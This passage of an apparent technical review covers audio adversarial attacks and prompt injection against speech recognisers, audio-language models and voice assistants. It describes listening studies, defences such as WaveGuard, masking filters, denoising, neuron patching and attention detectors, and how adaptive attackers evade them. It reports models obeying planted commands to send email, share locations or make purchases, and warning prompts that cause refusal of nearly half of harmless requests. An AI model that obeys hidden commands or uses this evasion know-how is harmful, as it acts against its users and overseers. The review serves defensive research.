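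Averaging over the whole clip had hidden how loud the perturbation was when no one was speaking. During speech it was nearly always below the limit by both measures, but before and after the word its average level exceeded the limit in most clips and was less than 20 dB below the background in about half. Vadillo and Santana chose shared perturbations because those computed for individual recordings were "undoubtedly imperceptible" in an initial trial. An attacker who has the recording in advance can therefore hide a change much better than one who must prepare a single sound for many recordings. SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning* describes a later version of the study with 36 people.

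Hearing a difference in a side-by-side test is much easier than becoming suspicious of a single clip. When the 18 people judged clips one at a time, they rated 33% of the altered clips as natural, but only 65.5% of the clean ones. They recognised about 94% of the commands correctly across clean and altered clips, so the perturbation didn't make the words hard to understand.

Listening tests differ a good deal in what they ask, which makes their results hard to compare.

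| Study | Listeners | What they had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadillo and Santana | 18 | Which of two clips matches a third | Right in 55.6% to 97.2% of trials |
| Vadillo and Santana | 18 | How natural a single clip sounds | 33% of altered clips rated natural |
| Chen and colleagues (AdvReverb) | 30 | How likely a clip is to be altered | Equal error rates from 0.06 to 0.37 |
| *Hearing Without Noticing* | 200 | Whether a clip played aloud is harmless | 55.6% of people thought so |

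The last row comes from *Hearing Without Noticing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The attack hides commands in music and needs no access to the recogniser's internals. The researchers tested it on five commercial speech-recognition services and three voice assistants. They chose songs that suited the attack and shaped the changes to the audio around what people pay attention to, rather than only making them small. The 55.6% figure improved on earlier methods by more than 20%.

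It also means that 44.4% of people did not take the sound for harmless. If listeners judge independently, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* becomes suspicious is

$$0.556^{\,n}$$

or about 31% for two people and 17% for three. These figures probably overstate the risk to the attacker at home, because people in a study know that they should be listening for something. Somebody cooking dinner with the radio on doesn't.

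*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) used a stricter panel, 20 people with a background in music, to judge songs altered to fool a detector of AI-generated singing. They heard 150 clips over loudspeakers and 150 over good headphones. They had to flag suspicious noise in single clips and, when clips were paired, differences from the original. Headphones and musical training make small flaws easier to hear, so the panel's results give a cautious estimate of what most people would miss.

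Liu and colleagues instead attacked an agent while people were interacting with it. The 20 volunteers came from the team's own laboratory, were aged 20 to 40 and had normal hearing. The researchers played the attack audio on a smartphone and used a signal generator to modulate it onto a carrier. They recorded whether people noticed the sound, whether they understood it, and whether the agent received and carried out the command. The attacks remained effective outdoors and in crowded public places. Testing people during an interaction is closer to real use than asking them to rate clips, but members of a research laboratory are an unusual sample, and a signal generator is awkward to use unseen in a crowd.

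A longer command also gives the attacker more to hide. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reported that people did not notice its attacks in a listening experiment. But *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* points out that those attacks carried phrases of only two or three words.

### When nobody is listening

All these tests assume that someone hears the sound. People often give a recording to an assistant because they don't want to listen to it. Someone who asks for a summary of an hour-long meeting may never play the file, and an agent that fetches media automatically may process a recording while its owner is asleep. In these cases, even a clearly spoken instruction can reach the assistant without anyone noticing.

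Spot checks help little. Suppose an attacker has altered 15 seconds of an hour-long recording, and an inspector listens to one minute chosen at random. The minute overlaps the altered part only if it starts during that part or less than 60 seconds before it, which covers 75 of the 3,540 possible starting seconds. The chance is about 2%, and the inspector would still have to recognise the sound as an attack.

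If nobody is listening, it doesn't matter whether the sound is noticeable. This weakens both the argument for computed perturbations and the argument against them. Chen and colleagues strictly require imperceptibility because, they argue, the attack takes place in the user's presence. That is true of a meeting, or of a song that someone plays before asking about it. But in their example of an agent that retrieves media without the user's awareness, the attacker could use plain speech if the model follows it. A computed sound would then be worth the effort mainly because it can control models that ignore spoken instructions.

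### Are altered sounds harder to notice than altered pictures?

The case for audio-only attacks rests partly on the claim that people or systems detect tampering less easily in sound than in pictures. Hussain and colleagues state that audio manipulation is "significantly harder to detect than visual perturbations" and cite *Ghost in the Radio* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2024). That paper's abstract doesn't support the comparison, because it mentions neither pictures nor a test of what people notice. It describes an attack that transmits altered audio to a radio, whose loudspeaker then misleads a speech recogniser. Mixing the attack with environmental noise made it more robust, and it succeeded against commercial recognisers more than half the time.

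Hussain and colleagues collected no human judgements of their own, and their most effective perturbations were stronger than the soundtracks they altered. In 2019, Qin and colleagues claimed nearly the opposite, that attackers could alter images imperceptibly but people could easily identify the perturbations in targeted attacks on speech recognisers. Masking and echoes have since made sound attacks less conspicuous, which has narrowed the gap between image and sound attacks but not closed it.

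An attack through sound could be harder or easier to notice than one through a picture. It may be harder because a sound is gone once it has played, while a viewer can study a picture for as long as they like and compare it with another copy. But people hear sounds from every direction, even while looking elsewhere, whereas an altered picture goes unnoticed if no one looks at it. Even a faint hiss is hard to ignore in a silent room.

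A fair comparison would alter the sound in some videos and the picture in others, adjust both attacks until they fooled the same model equally often, and then ask the same people which videos seemed wrong. None of the listening tests described here included pictures. Until someone runs this experiment, the idea that people are less likely to notice altered sound is a poor reason to rank audio attacks above visual ones. A better reason is that audio attacks can reach a device whose camera points elsewhere.

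## Why harmful sound is hard to filter out

If people can't reliably notice an attack, software might remove or flag it before the model acts. This works when the unwanted sound differs measurably from the wanted one, as the hum of a power supply differs from speech. An attacker can avoid many of these differences.

An ordinary filter weakens some frequencies and leaves others alone. Write *X*(*f*) for the speech at frequency *f*, *D*(*f*) for the perturbation, and *H*(*f*) for the factor by which the filter multiplies both. After filtering, the ratio of their powers is

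$$\frac{|H(f)\,X(f)|^2}{|H(f)\,D(f)|^2} = \frac{|X(f)|^2}{|D(f)|^2}$$

Filtering doesn't change how strong the speech is relative to the perturbation at any single frequency. It helps only by removing frequencies where the perturbation is strong and the speech carries little information. If an attacker moves the perturbation into the frequencies that carry the words, the filter can't remove it without removing the words too.

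A speech recogniser can treat everything except speech as unwanted, but an audio-language model often can't, because the user may be asking about the background. Hou and colleagues tried to protect models from misleading background sounds with a prompt that told them to ignore noises "such as water flow, wind, toilet flushes, sea waves, or crickets". But the user's question was where the conversation took place, which those sounds help to answer. With the prompt, the share of attacks resisted rose by 2 to 5 percentage points on four models and fell by 2 points on the fifth.

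### Band limits

The simplest defence is to keep only the frequencies that matter most for speech. In *Dompteur* (2021), Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues trained versions of the speech recogniser Kaldi on different frequency ranges. They then attacked each version using 20 recordings, with full knowledge of its frequency limits.

| Frequencies kept | Successful attacks | Word error rate on clean speech |
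|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 5.90% |
| 300–5,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 5.94% |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 11 of 20 | 6.40% |
| 500–7,000 Hz | 20 of 20 | 6.50% |
| 500–5,000 Hz | 17 of 20 | 6.33% |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 12 of 20 | 7.09% |

Even the narrowest frequency range stopped fewer than half of the attacks. The successful perturbations were about equally strong in every version because the attack put more of the perturbation into the remaining frequencies. A mild limit is still worth having, because keeping only 200 to 7,000 Hz lowered the word error rate on clean speech from 5.90% to 5.55%.

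### Comparing two transcripts

A defender can also use a perturbation's fragility to detect it. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a deliberate distortion *g*. They flag the recording if

$$d\big(C(x),\,C(g(x))\big) > t$$

where *C* is the recogniser, *d* is the share of characters that differ between the transcripts, and *t* is a threshold. Ordinary speech should produce nearly the same text both times. A perturbation computed for the exact original samples should lose its effect, so that the attacker's phrase turns back into something like the words actually spoken.

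The team tried five distortions. Three are simple: rounding the samples more coarsely, resampling to a lower rate and back, and weakening very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description. Mel inversion reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram and estimates a new waveform from it. Linear predictive coding (LPC) fits a simple model of the human vocal tract to each short stretch of the recording, then synthesises the stretch again from that model.

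When attackers were unaware of the defence, all five detected targeted attacks with 95% to 100% accuracy and an untargeted attack with 83% to 92%. Untargeted attacks are harder to catch this way because they garble the original words rather than replacing them with a very different phrase.

The researchers then designed an attack against their own detector, which had to produce the chosen phrase *y* both before and after the distortion:

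$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The table shows the detector's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks an attacked clip as more suspicious than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column compares the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording. All of these attacks targeted the DeepSpeech recogniser.

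| Distortion | AUC, unaware attacker | AUC, adaptive attacker | Peak of the adaptive perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | −36.7 dB |
| Resampling | 1.00 | 0.31 | −32.7 dB |
| Frequency filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | −44.1 dB |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 | −29.4 dB |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | −29.4 dB |

Scores below 0.5 mean that attacked recordings looked cleaner than genuine ones. The attacker had trained the attack to make the two transcripts agree, and they matched more closely than transcripts of ordinary speech did.

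Mel inversion and LPC held up much better, since a perturbation has to remain in the compact description to affect the second transcript. To defeat Mel inversion, the attack needed about 30 times the amplitude needed against an undefended recogniser. The perturbation's peak was then only 15 dB below that of the speech, loud enough for people to hear. This is a good result for a defence that needs no retraining, although it comes from 100 recordings, one recogniser and one way of computing the attack.

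The method is harder to apply to audio-language models because they answer questions instead of only transcribing, and two good answers may use different words. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities a model gave to possible output tokens before and after a distortion. With rounding, resampling, filtering and LPC, the AUC for detecting AudioHijack stayed below 0.6, little better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the distortions didn't remove the echo-like perturbation and that the probabilities were too unstable to be useful. They didn't test Mel inversion, which had done best in the original study, so their results don't rule out the approach.

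A related detection method hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its output probabilities changed. The method had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 and an equal error rate of 21% to 36%. Even in the best case, it would miss about a fifth of attacks and flag about a fifth of clean recordings.

Comparing transcripts also can't detect a plainly spoken command. The command survives the distortion as well as any other speech does, so it appears in both transcripts.

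### Removing what people can't hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues took the masking calculation that attackers use to hide perturbations and turned it into a defence. For each moment *n* and frequency *k*, their filter compares the level of the sound *S* with the hearing threshold *H*:

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter multiplies the sound by *M*, which deletes everything at or below the threshold. Raising the margin *Φ* makes the filter stricter. At 0 dB it removes only sounds that people shouldn't be able to hear, and at higher settings it also removes faint audible sounds. The recogniser is trained on filtered speech so that it can work without the removed sounds.

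As the team expected, the original masked attack never worked against this system. An adaptive attacker, who took the filter into account when computing the attack, did much better. The table covers attacks on 50 speech recordings, all with the same four-word target phrase. The signal-to-noise ratio is averaged over 16-millisecond segments and includes only successful attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Average SNR |
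|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Filter at the hearing threshold | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| 6 dB margin | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| 12 dB margin | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| 14 dB margin | 0 of 50 | – |

At the normal threshold, the defence prevented none of the attacks, but the perturbations became louder. Preventing all 50 attacks required a 14 dB margin, which raised the word error rate on clean speech to 7.83%, about 40% higher than the 5.55% for the same recogniser with only a band limit. A model that answers questions about background sounds would presumably lose more accuracy, because the filter would delete some of the faint sounds a user might ask about.

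Eisenhofer and colleagues wanted their filter to force attackers to make a noise people would hear, not to stop every attack. In a listening test with 355 people, the attacked clips were clearly distinguishable from clean ones, but this helps only if somebody is listening. The filter also gave less protection when the attacker started from music. At its normal threshold, all 50 attacks on music succeeded, with an average SNR of 26.35 dB, compared with 45 successes at 23.26 dB for the attack without masking on ordinary Kaldi. When the filter used a 12 dB margin, only three attacks succeeded.

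In the AudioHijack paper, Chen and colleagues left masked perturbations out of their comparison of ways to hide an attack because, citing *Dompteur*, they said simple filtering easily removes them. The results above support this only for an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who knows about it can still succeed every time at the normal threshold, though with a louder perturbation. A defender would also have to retrain the recogniser. When Eisenhofer and colleagues fed filtered speech to a Kaldi model that hadn't been trained on it, the model's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%.

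AudioHijack itself would probably pass through such a filter largely intact, because its echoes are meant to be audible and to sound harmless.

### Denoising and added noise

Purification means cleaning the recording without knowing what the attack looks like. A denoiser estimates the steady background and subtracts it. Another method adds random noise to drown out the attacker's pattern. Noise ten times as powerful as a perturbation with an SNR of 20 dB lowers the recording's SNR to 10 dB, and a stronger perturbation requires louder noise.

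*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) measured how much both methods degrade Qwen2-Audio's performance on harmless recordings. The first two columns are word error rates on easier and harder audiobook speech. The last is the quality, from 1 to 10, of the model's answers about a range of sounds. The bottom two rows are for patching, a different method that changes values inside the model.

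| Defence | Easier speech | Harder speech | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoising | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Added noise, weakest setting | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| Added noise, strongest setting | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
| Patching 10% of the audio encoder | 2.86% | 6.27% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of the language model | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |

Denoising raised the share of jailbreak recordings that produced no harmful answer from 20.5% to 99.2%, but it also increased word errors by nearly 30%. Adding noise caused far more word errors. At the strongest setting, the model got more than half the words wrong in the harder speech.

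The 99.2% figure probably overstates how well the denoiser works. The scoring software checked for signs that the model had complied, and counted irrelevant or meaningless replies as safe. That is reasonable for a jailbreak, where the defender only needs the model not to help the attacker. It is less informative when a stranger tampers with the audio reaching someone else's assistant, because the user needs the assistant to keep working.

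The attacker also hadn't prepared for the denoiser. One who had might do better, just as Roh and colleagues turned the codec EnCodec from a protection into a tool for attack. A defender can choose a purifier at random for each recording, but an attacker can respond by averaging over many purifiers, as attackers already do with many rooms.

### Changing or watching the inside of the model

Instead of cleaning the recording, a defender can intervene where it does its damage. Djanibekov and colleagues looked for the artificial neurons that react most to a perturbation, by averaging the change in each neuron's output *A* over the *N* steps of a recording:

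$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|A(x_n+\delta_n) - A(x_n)\big|$$

One defence changes the outputs of the most sensitive neurons by setting them to zero, adding a constant, or replacing them with the values that clean audio would have produced. The last method, called patching, worked best. With 5% of the language model's neurons patched, the model resisted most attacks and its answers were as good as before. Adding a constant in the audio encoder also appeared to make the model safe, but only because the model understood almost nothing, with a word error rate of 86% on easy speech.

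The high safety scores and the good answers come from two different set-ups. To measure safety, the team took the clean values from the original, unattacked recording. A real defender wouldn't have that recording, and if they did, they could use it directly. To measure usefulness, the team took the values from a denoised copy, as a real product would have to. The practical version may well be safe too, since the denoiser did well on its own, but the main experiments don't establish this. That version also takes about three times as much computation as running the model normally.

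Djanibekov and colleagues tested their defense against an attacker who could see inside the model, which they argue makes the attacker highly capable. But that attacker computed the sounds against the undefended model, and the main experiments include no attack designed around the patching. *WaveGuard* shows how much this can matter, since three of its distortions went from near-perfect detection to worse than guessing when attacks were designed around them.

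Chen and colleagues got their best results by measuring the model's attention, which AudioHijack pulls towards the altered audio. In each layer, they subtracted the attention on the instruction from the attention on the audio, then trained a simple classifier on the differences. The classifier caught 93% of the attacks (its recall), and 98% of the clips it flagged were attacks (its precision).

They also tested an adaptive attacker, who settles for a smaller share of the model's attention. The attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, while the detector's precision dropped to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, meaning it missed 31% of attacks instead of 7%. The attack becomes less reliable but harder to detect, which is worthwhile for anyone who can publish many files. Even so, the detector was the most successful of the defences tested against AudioHijack. It needs the model's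 attention values, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

### Asking the model to be careful

Adding a warning to the prompt takes much less effort than any of these measures. Chen and colleagues gave Voxtral-Mini a prompt that explained auditory prompt injection and showed one harmless and one malicious example. AudioHijack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for every behaviour they tested except refusals and phishing links. A warning is of limited use when the altered audio draws the model's attention away from the text containing the warning.

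They also asked the model to check its own reply against the user's instruction and report any sign of injection. This check caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of clean recordings. It did better with openly malicious replies, but hardly ever caught those in which the model claimed to hear nothing or refused to help, since a model might also give such replies without an attack.

### When attacks are rare

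A false-alarm rate of 4% sounds tolerable, but almost every recording a real assistant receives is harmless. Suppose 10 clips in 10,000 contain an attack. The self-check would catch about 3 of the 10. It would also flag 4% of the 9,990 harmless clips, or about 400. In general, if a share *p* of clips are attacks, and a detector catches a share *T* of them and wrongly flags a share *F* of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

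$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.28}{0.001 \times 0.28 + 0.999 \times 0.04} \approx 0.7\%$$

Roughly one alarm in 144 would be real. For even half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one clip in 3,600. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues make the same point about voice assistants, whose users give far more legitimate commands than attackers give malicious ones. They recommend Mel inversion partly because it caught more adaptive attacks than any alternative they tested when they allowed almost no false alarms.

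The attention detector's precision of 0.98 would also fall when attacks are rare. If its test set contained equal numbers of attacked and clean clips, the reported figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.9%. Among the same 10,000 clips, it would catch 9 attacks and raise about 190 false alarms, so about 5% of its alarms would be real. Against the adaptive attacker, it would catch 7 attacks and raise about 770 false alarms. How disruptive these false alarms are depends on how the system responds. Blocking 190 harmless recordings would annoy people, while asking for confirmation before sending an email might not.

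### When the harmful sound is audible

Removing perturbations does not stop harmful requests made in ordinary speech, so defenders also have to examine what the sound means. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. One was VoiceShield, a classifier based on Whisper that screens the audio before the model receives it, and the other was a warning prompt. The first six rows show how often the models gave a harmful answer, and the last shows how often they refused a harmless request.

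| Spoken request | No defence | VoiceShield | Warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked directly | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| With a standard jailbreak text | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Wrapped in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Buried in harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of several voices, accents and emotions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of several changes to speed, pitch or noise | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
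| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the standard jailbreak texts but barely hindered attackers who could try different voices. The warning prompt worked against every attack, reducing the average success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, but it also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. People would soon stop using an assistant that refused anywhere near that many of their requests. The harmless requests came from a jailbreak benchmark, though, so everyday requests might be refused less often.

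These are all jailbreaks. For instructions planted by a third party, Hou and colleagues found that warning prompts had very uneven effects. A prompt telling the model to put the user's question first raised the share of planted questions resisted from 48% to 75% for SALMONN and from 10% to 32% for Qwen2-Audio, but only from 3% to 5% for GPT-4o-audio-preview.

The strongest published result against audible attacks comes from SALMONN-Guard, which Yang and colleagues built to stop their own attacks, made by combining ordinary sounds. It is a version of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, further trained on about 10,000 examples to judge speech, background sound and the accompanying text together. A text filter can't catch an attack when the typed question looks innocent and the danger is in the recording.

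| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech overlapping harmless speech | 37.25% | 12.93% |
| Harmful sound behind harmless speech | 88.56% | 5.16% |
| Dangerous dialogue with an innocent-looking question | 63.93% | 14.08% |
| All attacks | 66.75% | 11.32% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall figure as around 20%, not 11.32%, but either would be a large improvement. The guard also handled two kinds of attack absent from its training. It let through none of the recordings that spelled out harmful words and 3% of those with edited speech.

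The detector raised no false alarms on 400 harmless clips. That is encouraging, but 400 clips are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough. If the true rate were 0.75%, the detector would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in a test of this size, but it would raise about 75 on 9,990 harmless clips.

Yang and colleagues didn't test SALMONN-Guard against computed perturbations. They published its weights, so an attacker could compute a sound that misleads both the guard and the model it protects.

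A more basic limit is that the guard checks for harmful content, which a planted command may not contain. "Send the notes to Anna" is a legitimate request when the phone's owner says it, but an attack when it comes from a stranger's video.

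## What a deployed assistant lets a false command do

A model that accepts "Send the notes to Anna" from a stranger's video hasn't yet sent anything. The assistant around it has to be listening, accept the voice, call the right tool, get past any request for confirmation and finish before the user steps in. The chance of harm is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \prod_{i} P(\text{step } i \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded})$$

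The table uses invented numbers to compare two attacks that mislead the model equally often.

| Step | Command played near a phone | Command hidden in a file given to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The device is listening | 0.5 | 1 |
| It accepts the voice | 0.6 | 1 |
| The sound misleads the model | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The model calls the right tool | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The call passes confirmation | 0.3 | 1 |
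| The action finishes before the user intervenes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All six | 0.045 | 0.65 |

The hidden file is 14 times as likely to do harm, although the model is no weaker. The steps also aren't independent, because one trick may defeat several safeguards. If the attacker near the phone can answer the confirmation request with another recording, the probability of passing that step rises from 0.3 towards 1, and the total probability of harm rises towards 0.15.

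In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) follow the same path through agents in homes, cars and robots. They conclude that protecting one stage doesn't necessarily protect the whole system. Recognizing a command correctly doesn't establish who gave it or whether that person had the authority to.

### Waking the device

A detector listens continuously for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and the assistant ignores commands until the detector hears it. The word isn't secret, so an attacker who uses ordinary speech can say it. Attacking with computed noise is harder, because the noise has to trigger the detector as well as mislead the language model. Some designs may remove this extra difficulty. Wang, Kang and colleagues describe SELMA, a single language model that detects the wake word, decides whether speech is meant for the device and transcribes it. In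 principle, one piece of computed noise could then mislead the model on all three tasks.

Detectors also make mistakes without an attacker. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), researchers played long recordings to smart speakers and counted how often they activated when nobody had said the wake word or anything related to it. The count was 8 for Apple's HomePod, 16 for Google Home, 99 for an Amazon Echo set to "Alexa" and 197 for Microsoft's Cortana. A collection of non-speech noises set off none of the speakers. Ordinary noise therefore seems unlikely to wake a device, but the experiment didn't include noise computed to wake one.

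A wake word protects only the start of a conversation, so it doesn't stop the attacks by Liu and colleagues, which overlap with the user's speech, or an attack in a recording that the user uploads.

### Recognising the speaker

Speaker recognition compares a voice with stored samples of the people allowed to give commands. In 2022, Alexa could learn its users' voices but didn't use this ability to restrict actions. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, attribute this to known attacks that might make speaker recognition accept a false voice. Amazon has since added an optional control for shopping. According to its *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, an owner can restrict orders to recognised household members, but this doesn't cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books, or payments through Amazon Pay.

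Liu and colleagues built a defence that needs no stored samples. It splits the incoming sound into a main voice and a second track, then compares the two speakers. It blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, seems to come from someone else and contains meaningful words. The defence cut the average success rate of ten kinds of disguised command from 49% to 14%. DolphinAttack-style ultrasonic commands still succeeded in 34% of trials, and commands in a foreign language in 29%.

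The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests against the background noise of a station, a street, a bus or a park. The rate rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting with several people talking. Someone who gave 20 harmless commands during such meetings would have about seven of them blocked. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in these cases, but acknowledge that this has a drawback too. Meetings are also one of the easier places for an attacker to join in.

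They expect the defence to be less reliable when the attacker replays the user's own voice or uses a good clone of it. The defence's design also leaves two other gaps. If the attacker plays a command while the user is silent, there is no second voice to compare. A computed noise might also control the agent without containing any words that the defence's own speech recogniser can detect, and the defence would then let it through.

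### Live voices and loudspeakers

An assistant could also check whether a voice came from a person or a loudspeaker, and Esposito and colleagues describe two methods. One detects low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and human voices don't. The other measures airflow from a person's mouth, which requires a sensor that the Echo Dot lacked. The Echo seemed to have some protection against replayed sound, because it stopped responding to certain recordings after they were played many times in a short period. Small changes to the recording got round this.

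Detecting replayed sound makes sense for a smart speaker, which should normally accept commands from people in the room. But it can't distinguish harmful audio from harmless audio in an uploaded video, because every voice there is a recording.

A smart speaker should also ignore its own output. It knows the signal it is playing, *s*, and can estimate how the room and its own casing alter that signal on the way to the microphone. It then subtracts the result from the microphone signal *y*:

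$$e = y - \hat{h} * s$$

Here *ĥ* is the estimated impulse response and *e* is the signal left for the recogniser. With a perfect estimate, the device would pick up its user over loud music without picking up any of its own output. But this can't remove the sound of a television across the room, because the device doesn't have the television's signal.

In 2022 the Echo obeyed commands from its own loudspeaker, so whatever cancellation it had wasn't enough. A simpler feature, which lowered the volume when the Echo heard the wake word, was more effective because it made the rest of a long command hard to recognise. With this feature working, even the best synthetic voices never got the Echo to dial a phone number. Esposito and colleagues then found a flaw that kept the volume up. With the flaw, the most successful voice got the Echo to dial correctly in more than 90% of attempts when it stood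 among other objects, and in 30% to 40% when it stood against a wall. Amazon rated the reported flaws as medium severity.

The team also tried commands hidden by computed perturbations. Some worked, but too rarely for a reliable attack, so the main experiments used plainly audible synthetic speech. This suggests that audible commands are the more practical danger, at least on that device.

### Asking the user first

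Esposito and colleagues measured how often their commands led to completed actions, using their own accounts and the flaw that kept the volume up.

| Action | Successes | Did the Echo ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Control lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Call a phone number | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| Buy an item | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Change a calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes |

The numbers are small enough that an attack with a true success rate of 55% would still make five purchases out of five about one time in twenty. But the spoken confirmations clearly added little security, because the attacker's audio could also answer "yes" to them.

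Users can also approve something they didn't intend to. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) showed that text notifications could make Gemini's voice assistant treat a "yes" to a harmless spoken question as consent to a hidden one. Google confirmed in November 2025 that it had mitigated this weakness.

A spoken code is a stronger check than a spoken "yes". Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes a four-digit code that owners can turn on. A single random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. But the owner has to say the code aloud, so anyone who hears or records it can use it later. A tap on an unlocked phone would be harder to fake, because an attacker with only sound can't touch the screen.

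A model may ask for confirmation even when no rule requires it. Voxtral-Mini often asked before sending email. This limited the calendar attack by Chen and colleagues to a 59% success rate, although the attacker's chosen text appeared in 89% of trials. The same attack succeeded in 83% of trials on Phi-4-Multimodal.

The question evidently helped, but asking it was a habit of the model, and the attacker was trying to control the model. Further training could weaken the habit, and an attacker might compute a sound that suppresses it. Ordinary software outside the model could instead hold every email until the user taps a button, and that rule would still apply even if the sound had completely misled the model.

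### Whether the user steps in

When a command needs no confirmation, the last protection is a user who notices it and reacts. Esposito and colleagues visited three households and played commands through an Echo while people were in different parts of the home. Everyone in the same room heard the commands, as did people in the next room with the door open. Nobody heard them from a non-adjacent room at least seven metres away.

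People who heard something odd didn't necessarily act on it. When the researchers secretly connected a device to the Echo, the Echo announced the connection aloud. Half of the participants worked out what had happened, but none considered it malicious. Only one tried to investigate, by asking Alexa, and the answer didn't reveal the connection. In a separate survey of 18 Echo owners, 27% knew that the green light meant a call was in progress. An attacker who made the Echo call them could therefore listen to the room for some time.

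Speed matters as well. Someone can cancel an order after reading the receipt, but has only seconds to stop a text message.

### What the products allow

Withholding a tool from the assistant is the safest way to prevent its misuse. The calendar attack by Chen and colleagues needed one tool to read the calendar and another to send email. Withholding either while the model processed an outside recording would have stopped the attack. A meeting assistant that can only write notes could still produce false minutes, but it couldn't send them to a stranger. *Voice Agents* (2026) recommends separate policies and audit records for authorisation, changes to stored memory and tool calls.

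Consumer products give their assistants much more freedom. In spring 2026, Gemini could make calls and send text messages from a locked Android phone if the owner had allowed it, according to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*. With further settings on, it could also read and reply to notifications on the lock screen, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*. Google stated in February 2025 that the user had to unlock the phone first for personal content such as the calendar. That requirement helps when the phone is lying on a table, but much less during a conversation with the assistant, because an unlocked phone doesn't prove that its owner gave the latest command.

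Google's assistant has also been stricter with some physical devices. In October 2025, ElPell and other users of Google's support forum complained that Gemini couldn't operate devices protected by a PIN, such as garage doors. The users wanted Google to remove that limit, which stops both the owner and an attacker who can use only sound.

Amazon lets owners limit voice shopping to recognised voices or turn it off, according to its *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*. Its newer assistant, Alexa+, can buy tickets, request rides and reserve tables through other companies. According to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*, the company providing the service sends a confirmation email after the order, which may help someone reverse a false order but can't prevent one.

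The best evidence that a recent product can carry out a false command from start to finish comes from the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant operates other apps. Liu and colleagues played an ultrasonic command while a user asked about the weather and a travel route. Despite any confirmation it may have required, the phone started sharing the user's live location in a map app and sent the link to the attacker by text message.

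In the volunteer trials, the phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands, and the participants seldom noticed them. This result is serious, but the trials used one phone and special ultrasonic equipment, so it doesn't give a success rate for a hidden perturbation in a video or for phones with different permissions.

### Which harms need precision

Attacks differ in how exactly they have to control the output.

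| Harm | Example | What the attack must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded answers | The assistant misses the request or refuses it | Any useless output, so an untargeted attack is enough |
| False information | A summary contains the attacker's claim | A chosen meaning, though many wordings will do |
| Unauthorised actions | The assistant makes a call or a purchase | Usually the right tool with the right details |
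| Leaked data | The assistant emails a calendar to a stranger | The right data and an exact destination |

Degrading the assistant's answers is the easiest attack. The 11 agents tested by Liu and colleagues correctly completed 76% of users' requests without an attack, but only 25% with a second command mixed in. Whispered commands took control in only 6% of trials but still cut correct completion to 23%. Some of this damage would probably occur whenever someone else talked over the user. *Voice Agents* also describes attacks that keep an agent talking, which prevents it from acting. For most people this is a nuisance, but it could be dangerous for someone who relies on a voice assistant to call for help.

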